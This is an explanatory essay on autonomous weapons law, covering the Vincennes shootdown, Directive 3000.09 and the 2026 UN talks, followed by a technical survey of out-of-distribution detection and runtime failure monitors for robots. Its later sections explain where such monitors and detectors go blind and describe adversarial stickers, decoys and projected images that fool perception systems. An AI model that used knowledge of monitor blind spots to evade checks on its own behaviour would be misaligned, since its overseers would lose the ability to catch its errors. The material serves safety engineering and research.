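Weapons free is defensible only if something else keeps friendly and civilian aircraft away, such as an airspace closure that everyone knows about. The commander is then relying on a high base rate of hostile aircraft. If an airliner strays in or a friendly jet returns by an unexpected route, the order gives it little protection. The duty to verify targets applies under any order.

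### Can these standards become numbers?

Parts of article 57 translate well into requirements for machines. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is close to the previous section's rule for when a machine should take another reading. To meet the duty to cancel an attack, a missile or drone needs a way to keep observing after launch and a way to abort, through its own software or a radio link.

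The weapons control orders can also become software settings, as the example above shows, but somebody must first decide what "recognised" means, which is difficult. No American rule gives a percentage for "reasonable certainty". The nearest comparison comes from criminal law, where judges whom the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed in 1982 put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90% on average. If a weapon fired at exactly that level of confidence, up to one shot in ten could be wrongful, and few militaries would accept that error rate over a friendly city.

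The law doesn't seem to set one fixed level of certainty. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, two specialists in the law of targeting, argued in 2019 that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the value of the target and the harm that a mistake would do. This is essentially the threshold rule, and it suggests that a machine should compute a threshold for each situation. To do that, the machine has to estimate the harms as well as the probability.

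The presumption of civilian status governs what to do with the doubt that remains after the software has estimated whether a target is military, so it belongs in the firing rule. A programmer could easily confuse it with a probability and build it into the estimate instead. Suppose that half the vehicles on a road belong to the enemy. If the programmer set the starting probability that a vehicle is the enemy's at 1% because the law presumes civilian status, the software's estimates would be wrong, even though the presumption still applies to each vehicle.

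Hostile intent is the hardest part of the rules of engagement to translate into something a machine can measure. A radar can measure speed, height and heading, but not what a person is about to do. To infer it, engineers would need records of many encounters in which the other side's intent was known, and such records are rare. They are also skewed, because when a crew shoots down an approaching aircraft, nobody finds out whether it would have attacked.

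Militaries have used numerical thresholds before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes that they expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. A minimum confidence for autonomous weapons could work in a similar way. A weapon would have to hold fire if its confidence were below the minimum, and any use of force above it would still have to meet all the other requirements of the law and the ROE.

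### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes's Aegis combat system, which linked radar, computers and missiles, recorded what it measured. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could so compare the data with what crew members had told the captain.

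| | Recorded data | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, at about 12,000 feet near the end | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The system had measured the aircraft correctly. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Once somebody had called the contact an F-14, the crew's reports fitted that label. Fogarty described this as "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort new information to match what they already expect. The captain, Will Rogers, had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The crew had radioed repeated warnings, many on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive, and had heard no reply.

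A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much the false reports mattered. Suppose that one in ten aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas towards the ship was a hostile military jet, and that a military code and a descent each multiplied the odds of a hostile jet by ten, while a civilian code and a climb each divided them by ten. The probability that the aircraft was hostile would then have been about 92% based on the reports that reached Rogers, but about 0.1% based on the data in the ship's computers.

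Whether a 92% probability that the aircraft was hostile was enough to fire depends on how many deaths Rogers expected from an attack. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. If Rogers had expected the same toll, and had known that an airliner might carry 290 people, the threshold for firing would have been 290/(290 + 37), or about 89%. If he had expected to lose the ship and all 350 people on board, it would have been about 45%. The law does not let an attacker trade civilian lives for sailors' lives in this way, but the calculation shows how much fear of losing the ship can reduce the certainty a commander requires before firing.

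After the attack on the Stark, the Navy emphasised that its rules of engagement did not require captains in the Gulf to wait for the other side to fire first. Rogers could therefore fire if he believed the aircraft demonstrated hostile intent, even without positively identifying it as an F-14. An unidentified aircraft that was approaching and ignoring warnings could meet that standard. Doubt about its identity no longer protected it, as it would have under the presumption of civilian status. The presumptions in Additional Protocol I would have been little help even if the United States had ratified it, because that part of the treaty chiefly protects civilians on land.

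Fogarty's investigation of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after mistaking it for an F-14, found no culpable negligence. The rules of engagement allowed the ship to fire but did not require it to. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and operated under the same general rules, had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. His ship had detected no radar emissions of the kind an attacking fighter would make, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships.

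A computer would probably have done better than the crew if its programmers had told it to check the recorded height and transponder code. But it would also have shot down Flight 655 if they had given it a simpler rule, such as firing at any aircraft that came within a certain distance and ignored warnings.

### The Minab school strike

Rules for cases of doubt protect no one if the attacker has no doubt. This may have been the problem in Minab, in southern Iran, where a strike during the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran hit a school and killed about 120 children.

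Those deaths are established, but it is not clear what caused them. In the operations against Iran, American forces were selecting targets with Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to analyse intelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cited reporting that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven. The group wrote that targeting mistakes had occurred in the operations and that it was unclear whether human analysts could properly assess the AI's recommendations. None of this shows that the software chose the school or misidentified it, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

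Article 52(3) names schools explicitly. Neither the United States nor Iran is bound by it, but the American presumption of civilian status would have covered the school too. But nobody has a reason to apply the presumption if an out-of-date database lists a building as military. Only a fresh check would reveal the error, which is why there is a duty to verify targets. If 1% of the buildings on a target list changed their use each year, about 96 entries in every 1,000 would be wrong after ten years without an update, and the computer would display them in the same way as the correct ones. Fast target selection leaves less time to check each entry. This was the concern at a hearing in Washington that Oliverio (2026) reported on in September in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

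### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates it to November 2012, and the current public version is from January 2023. The directive requires realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also lists a requirement that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts behaving in unintended ways.

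The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link may not pick new targets for itself.

These rules are sensible for a weapon that can detect that something has gone wrong. A drone can tell from its clock and navigation system that it has run out of time or left its permitted area (unless someone is jamming the navigation signal), but it has no similar way to tell that it has mistaken an ambulance for an army lorry. It would record the ambulance as the kind of target its commander intended, so the fallback rule would never take effect. The directive relies on testing before deployment to prevent such mistakes, which protects people only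 to the extent that the tests match the battlefield.

It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need before development and fielding. The exemption is understandable, since these defences often have only seconds to work. But they include Patriot and Aegis, which have a record of hitting friendly and civilian aircraft.

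The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Opinions differ on how much the directive should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest revision of the definitions.

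Senator Ruben Gallego was concerned about the speed of the change. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the new version would prevent them. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally so that the ally would expel American forces. Accident statistics would not capture that risk. Congress has considered writing its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft defence bill contains detailed provisions, while the House's version mostly instructs the Pentagon to take the same issues into account. It is uncertain whether either version will pass.

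### The 2026 dispute over reliability

The memorandum came a few months after a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the most advanced AI systems at the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently.

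The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement but would not let a supplier restrict lawful uses. It rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a sign that the department was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon. The published terms bar the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, which weakens the condition.

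The two sides disagreed more about who should judge reliability than about reliability itself. The White House memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Robustness is the more demanding requirement for a weapon because an enemy will try to create conditions that the designers did not expect. The memorandum gives no error rate for either, and orders officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. It also requires that no company be able to block or disable a system on which the military depends, so a supplier that came to doubt its model's reliability could warn the Pentagon but could not switch the model off.

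### Arkin's argument that machines can hold fire longer

So far, autonomy has looked like an added risk. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that it could become a safeguard. Arkin set out the case most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers in danger often fire before they are sure, because waiting could cost them their lives.
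2. A robot has no life to protect, so a military can accept its loss.
3. The robot can therefore wait for better evidence, move closer to look, or hold fire until somebody shoots at it.
4. Fear, anger and wishful interpretation do not distort its reading of the evidence. Arkin cites the Vincennes as an example of the human failing.
5. Engineers can add an "ethical governor", software that blocks any shot that would break the law or the ROE.
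6. Such a robot could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do in the same situations, and fewer civilians would die.

Arkin compares the robot with real soldiers and doesn't claim that it would be perfect. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Arkin also doesn't claim that existing robots are good enough, and has supported a moratorium until they are.

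Steps 1 to 3, the core of the argument, follow from the threshold rule. Suppose two soldiers at a checkpoint see a car approaching that may carry a bomb. Wrongly shooting would kill two civilians, and wrongly holding fire would kill both soldiers. If each life counts equally, they should fire when the probability of a bomb exceeds 50%. If a robot takes the soldiers' place and its loss is a hundredth as bad as theirs, the threshold rises to 99%. The robot can also let the car come much closer, which gives it time to gather more information.

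But if a single soldier is standing behind the robot, the threshold drops back to 66%. Arkin's argument holds only when the machine has nobody to protect, and in the best-documented military mistakes the weapons were protecting people. Patriot batteries guard troops and cities, and the weapons on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg guarded their crews. Removing the operators wouldn't remove the people such a system defends, so the pressure to fire early would remain. The argument is much stronger for a small ground robot searching an empty building, or a drone that can circle for an hour. Even then, a commander might order an expensive robot to defend itself, and the standing American rules allow units to protect designated property.

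Step 3 also assumes that waiting produces better evidence. If the robot's classifier has learned to classify rakes as rifles, ten more seconds of video will mostly repeat the mistake. The ethical governor in step 5 can't correct it either, because it checks whether a proposed shot is lawful given the perception software's output, and shooting an armed fighter usually is lawful. This seems the most serious weakness in the argument. A machine may well be calmer than a soldier, but that only helps if it has perceived the scene correctly.

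Many critics of autonomous weapons say that lethal decisions need human judgement or compassion, which no machine can have. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that these critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and feels for the victim. According to psychological research, real soldiers' perception narrows under stress, they see what they expect to see, and their anger can overwhelm their compassion. The objection that machines can't do what humans do is much weaker if the standard is how soldiers actually behave.

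Experience of combat doesn't lead everyone to Heller's conclusion. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) starts from a Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 and still argues for human judgement.

Heller is persuasive that soldiers perform badly, and the Vincennes supports the point, but showing that machines perform well requires separate tests. A fault in a classifier is also present in every robot that runs it, while a frightened soldier's mistake is limited to one checkpoint. People with all the failings Heller describes would still choose the training data, set the thresholds and compile the target lists.

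### Proposals for a ban, and the UN talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states to adopt a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants human supervisors who can intervene in time.

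The ICRC is mainly concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A commander can't verify a target that nobody has selected yet, and can't easily cancel a mistaken attack once the machine has begun it. Limits on where and for how long the weapon operates make the duties in article 57 easier to meet, because a commander can check a small area for an hour with some confidence, but not a whole province for a month.

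The distinction between people and objects also makes sense because a system is more likely to mislabel a person than an object. A tank is a military object by its nature, and it stays one unless its crew abandons or surrenders it. A person's protection can change within seconds without much change in appearance. A fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender becomes protected, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been a target. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that software should not make life-and-death decisions about people, and better sensors would not answer that objection. Evidence could in principle settle the disagreement between Arkin and the ICRC about predictability, but not their disagreement about ethics.

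States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia have opposed new binding rules. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026.

That year's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, did not produce one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported such an instrument halfway through the week. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By early on Saturday 21 November, supporters had reduced this to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".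 Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and that whether the instrument will be binding remains undecided until the group makes its recommendation.

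Any one state can still block a binding protocol. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Campaigners took that route for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. It has more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

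## Detecting input unlike the training data

Rules for handling uncertain perceptions only help if the machine can detect the uncertainty. A neural network trained on daytime traffic will still produce a label and a probability when its camera films a snowstorm, and the probability may be high. Engineers call input that differs from a model's training data out-of-distribution (OOD), and the model's output for such input may be unreliable. OOD detection is the attempt to recognise this input before the output controls the brakes, the gripper or the trigger.

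A detector gives each input *x* a score *s(x)*, which should be higher for less familiar input, and flags *x* if *s(x)* exceeds a threshold *t*. Engineers usually set *t* from familiar input alone, because they can't collect examples of everything the machine may meet. If they choose *t* so that 95% of familiar images score below it, the detector will wrongly flag about 5% of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images it catches depends on what those images are.

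Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar input is, so when such input is rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, like the radar in the earlier example.

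### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score comes from the classifier's output. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed treating low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input, so that *s(x)* is 1 minus the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. The person on foot in the first section, whose most probable label was bicyclist at 0.48, would score 0.52. They offered this method as a baseline for others to beat and showed its weakness. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its confidence was 91%.

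Part of the trouble is how classifiers compute probabilities. The network produces a raw score for each label, raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the top label 98.7%, and so do 5, 0 and 0, although the top raw score is twice as high in the first case. Later methods therefore use the raw scores directly. *CORE* (2026) points out that these methods still miss unfamiliar images that get confident scores, because the raw scores reflect only the aspects of an image that the classifier uses to tell its labels apart.

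Other detectors measure distance inside the network. Before its final layer, a classifier has turned the image into a list of numbers called features, and images of the same class tend to form a cluster. A common distance score, the Mahalanobis distance, is

*s(x)* = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*z* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>),

where *z* is the image's features, *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the average for class *c*, and Σ describes how much familiar images normally vary. Suppose that cars in the training data typically vary by 1 unit in one feature and by 10 units in another, unrelated one. An image that is 5 units off in the first feature adds 25 to the score, while one that is 5 units off in the second adds only 0.25. How well this works depends on the type of network. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, feature-based methods showed the largest gap in performance between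 convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image models.

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ. Suppose five networks put the chance that a figure is a pedestrian at 95%, 80%, 50%, 15% and 10%. The average is 50%, and the wide spread suggests that the training data didn't settle how to classify such a picture. If all five gave 50%, the average would be the same, but the picture would probably be ambiguous in a familiar way, such as a distant figure at dusk. Running five networks takes about five times the computing power of running one, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

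*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes the fourth family as reconstruction-based. These methods use a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network might reduce a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels from 3,072 numbers to 100. Because it was trained only on familiar pictures, it should rebuild others badly, so the score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. However, some pictures are easier to rebuild than others. A blank white lorry side may score as familiar even if the training data contained none, while an ordinary gravel road may score as strange.

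### Unfamiliar input that looks familiar

None of these scores directly measures whether an input is unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic flaw of detectors built on classifiers. Confidence shows whether the model is unsure which known label to assign, and distance shows whether the features are unusual. A classifier that learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the features the classifier uses to identify cats.

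In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that distinguish them, and its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

More training data didn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues tested larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures. Even with this unfair advantage, it couldn't fully separate the harder sets, so no method that relies on those features could. Restricting the distance score to the most informative directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10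 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and a choice that helped with one set made the score worse on others.

Detection also has mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given only familiar data, gets ever closer to the best achievable error as the data grow. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar input under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do this if familiar and unfamiliar input may overlap. Roughly, this is because different kinds of unfamiliar input can follow the same training data. The best detector accepts every grey shape if all the unfamiliar input is bright orange, but rejects some grey shapes if much of that input is grey. An algorithm that has only the familiar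 data must produce the same detector in both cases.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, the task is learnable for detectors built from standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition in principle, but the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures has about 7,400 digits. The results are more encouraging when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

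Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are less pessimistic. A stricter definition of learnability requires one amount of training data that suffices for all situations. They let the amount depend on the situation, and OOD detection then becomes learnable in several cases where it was not under the stricter definition. This is encouraging for researchers but less useful for someone certifying a car, who would need to know how much data is enough before knowing what the car will encounter.

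### Novelty and danger are different things

As the first section explained, anomalies and errors can occur separately, so even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a robot's errors and raise some needless alarms. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should therefore ask whether the whole robot remains competent in unfamiliar conditions, and not only whether one model's input is unfamiliar. For example, a robot loading a dishwasher can ignore a strange wallpaper pattern.

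Agia tested three detectors that compared robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs. In a simulator, a pair of robots had to close boxes whose size and proportions differed from those in training, and they succeeded 41% of the time. All three detectors raised an alarm in every run with these boxes, so the alarms did not distinguish failures from successes.

Distance scores also become less accurate when the task changes. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested a Mahalanobis detector on the robot model OpenVLA in simulation. Its balanced accuracy was 67% on tasks from its training data and 51% on new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector caught and the share of successful runs it did not flag, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 50%.

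The reverse case, in which a failure develops without any unusual image, is more dangerous. A gripper may close a centimetre too high on a mug, lift it slightly tilted, and then carry it too near the edge of a shelf. Each camera image looks much like the training images, so a detector that examines them one by one has nothing to flag until the mug falls.

### Ordinary objects in misleading combinations

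A lorry carrying a set of traffic lights contains nothing unusual. A car's software may correctly detect the lorry, the lights and the road, yet wrongly conclude that the lights apply to it. A stop sign printed on a billboard can cause the same kind of mistake, and so can a tank on a plinth in a town square, which an autonomous weapon might label correctly and still be wrong to attack. Roboticists call these semantic anomalies: each object is normal, but the combination is misleading. (Fang and colleagues use the term differently, for anything outside a single known class.)

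Scores based on pixels or features tend to miss scenes that combine familiar objects in an unusual way, because every part of the image is familiar. Recognising such scenes takes some knowledge of the world, such as the fact that towns put old tanks on plinths. In 2023 Amine Elhafsi and colleagues proposed getting this knowledge from a large language model. An object detector lists what the camera shows, and the language model assesses whether anything on the list could lead the robot to act unsafely. The method worked on examples such as a truck carrying traffic lights, but it is slow, and the language model can't assess objects that the detector misses.

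Rohan Sinha and colleagues addressed the speed problem in 2024 with a two-stage design. A fast check converts the scene description into numbers and compares them with those of earlier, uneventful scenes. Only scenes that look unusual go to the language model for slower reasoning. The fast check has the same weakness as other distance scores, since a misleading scene whose description resembles a harmless one never reaches the language model.

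The Tempe crash was arguably a semantic anomaly. A person, a bicycle and a road are all ordinary, but the NTSB found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A detector that checked only whether the objects were familiar would probably have raised no alarm.

### Monitors that watch the robot's behaviour

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm if it detects signs of a problem. Several recent monitors for robots check the robot's behavior, either in addition to or instead of checking whether the scene is novel. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presented Agia's Sentinel, one of the first such monitors for current robot models.

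Sentinel's first check tracks how much these robots change their plans during a run. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a plan covers 16 movements and the robot replans after 8, both plans cover the next 8. Sentinel samples many possible plans each time, measures how much the old and new sets differ over the shared movements, and adds up the differences during the run. A robot that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again builds up a high total. The alarm sounds when the total passes a level that 95% of successful runs stay below. On the unfamiliar boxes, this check detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs.

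But a robot can also fail smoothly, by stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel also sends video to a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit somebody. On simulated tasks with mostly smooth failures, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures, and the two checks together caught 93%. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) found that two signals that need much less computation also complement each other. One worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements, the other when it kept retrying the same action, and only the combination was reliable across tasks.

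Checking whether an object's label stayed consistent over time might have helped in Tempe. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the software had changed the woman's label at least four times. Braking to a stop took 2.2 seconds, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the fourth change would have left just enough time. But nobody has published how often the labels of harmless objects changed as frequently, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

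Three monitors from 2026 take different approaches:

- Progress Probes, by Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimates how much of the task remains from the robot model's internal activity, using a simple linear formula fitted to successful runs. If the task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10. If the estimate at that point is 80%, the robot is 30 percentage points behind, and the monitor raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a set limit. Each check takes 0.026 milliseconds.
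- Hide-and-Seek, by Park and colleagues, learns from successful and failed runs without being told when a failure began. Its training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in any successful one, then pushes the scores after the sharpest rise above those before it.
- ReAP, by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also learns from both kinds of run. One part scores the current camera image. The other predicts what the robot's next few movements will lead to and scores the prediction, so it can raise an alarm while the scene still looks normal.

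| Monitor | Balanced accuracy on real robots | Balanced accuracy in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 95% (pushing a chair, 20 runs) | 94% (closing a box) |
| Progress Probes | Not reported; AUROC 0.78 (six tasks, 120 runs) | About 80% (six tasks, 600 runs) |
| ReAP | 71% folding cloth, 80% picking up cubes, 90% stacking plates (40 runs each) | 77–87% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 91–97% (eight tasks with cubes and kitchen objects) | 71–89% |

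These figures can't be used to rank the monitors, because the robots, tasks and alarm thresholds differed. The real-robot tests were also small. Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs, but a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would still catch 10 out of 10 in about one in 20 such tests. Sentinel did worse in two later comparisons, which tested its consistency check without the video check. The consistency check scored 55–72% on ReAP's three real tasks, and on the real arm that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, it had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

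Progress Probes did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans, with an AUROC of 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the model's internal activity much. But when they fitted the probe only to other tasks, it scored 0.84 on the same task. With a difference that large, 20 runs per task are probably too few to support conclusions about any single task.

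*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) shows more clearly what a monitor can miss. On a real robot working at a stove, its monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successful runs. On a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six failures at the second cup but missed all four at the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

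A monitor for irreversible actions has to raise the alarm early, and the results for early detection are weaker. In simulation, with false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, Progress Probes caught none of the failures in the first quarter of the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. Hide-and-Seek and ReAP raised their alarms before the failure began by an average of 2–8% of the length of the run, or about one to five seconds in a one-minute task. These averages exclude failures that the monitor missed, and they are approximate because AI models estimated when each failure started.

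Some of the early warnings may also be due to chance. In one simulated test with OpenVLA, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures but also raised alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. A monitor with that many false alarms will sometimes raise one in a run that later happens to fail, and the test counts it as an early warning. With another robot model, π0, ReAP caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms in only 3 of 90 successful runs. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging monitors by whether acting on the alarm would still help, which seems a better standard for a machine that can do lasting harm.

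### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of checks raises a false alarm about every ten seconds if it checks ten times a second. In a one-minute task it makes 600 checks, and if the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm is 0.99<sup>600</sup>, or about 0.2%. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% per minute, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one check in 11,700.

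The usual remedy is to smooth the monitor's output over time, for example by requiring several flags before the alarm sounds. This makes false alarms far rarer but delays real ones. The table assumes that the monitor flags half of all checks once there is a real problem, and that the car is travelling at 54 km/h, as in the earlier example.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in a real emergency | Distance travelled meanwhile |
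|---|---|---|---|
| Any single flag | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.5 metres |
| Three flags in the last five checks | About 5 hours | 0.6 seconds | 9 metres |
| Three flags in a row | About 28 hours | 1.3 seconds | 20 metres |

Requiring three flags in a row removes nearly all the false alarms, but the car then travels more than 16 metres, its stopping distance, before the alarm. The looser rule halves the delay and still allows only about five false alarms a day. A more sensitive monitor would do better under either rule. If it flagged 90% of checks during a real problem, three flags in a row would take less than 0.3 seconds on average.

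These figures again assume independent errors. A shadow that triggers the monitor for two seconds will produce about 20 false flags in a row, and neither rule will prevent the alarm.

Designers can also control false alarms over a whole run. Sentinel does this by comparing its running total with the totals from successful runs. Hide-and-Seek and ReAP use conformal prediction, a statistical method covered in the next section, to set thresholds that vary during the run. Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off using the part of ReAP that scores camera images. Setting the threshold separately for each moment gave a balanced accuracy of 62%, and the first alarm in a failed run came 15% of the way through on average. Setting it for the run as a whole raised balanced accuracy to 74% but delayed the average first alarm to 45% of the way through, counting missed failures as 100%.

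Even a 5% false-alarm rate per run can make most alarms false if the robot rarely fails. Suppose a robot does 480 one-minute tasks in an eight-hour day and fails at one in 100. A monitor that catches 90% of failures would raise about 4 correct alarms and 24 false ones. A person who had to respond to all 28 would soon learn that most were false. In the tests described above, the robots often failed in a quarter to a half of their runs, so a much larger share of the alarms was correct.

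### Input that somebody designed to deceive

An adversary can deliberately choose input that a novelty detector will accept. A decoy, for example, is made to look exactly like a real target. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that, according to a senior Ukrainian official, Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden replicas of American rocket launchers. Drone operators had mistaken the replicas for real launchers. An autonomous weapon with a well-calibrated novelty detector could have made the same mistake with even more confidence.

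Altered road signs cause the opposite error, in which a system misidentifies a real object or misses it. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mislabeled it in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. Other researchers found that the altered signs did not fool standard object detectors, which have to find a sign in a larger scene. Eykholt's group then designed new versions, which a widely used detector missed in 63.5–72.5% of frames outdoors. These figures probably overstate the danger to a car that combines many frames, since it needs to detect the sign in only some of them. But requiring several detections in a row to suppress false alarms would partly undo that protection.

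Projected images can make a vehicle detect an object that isn't there. In 2020 Ben Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked for it. In another test they showed a road sign for a fraction of a second in a digital billboard's video, and the car stopped in the road. By the threshold rule, even a small chance of a real pedestrian justifies braking, so the better remedy is to improve the evidence. Nassi's group built a check from four small networks that separately examine an object's brightness, surface, depth and surroundings. In their tests it recognised 99.4% of the objects it was meant to catch, with no false alarms.

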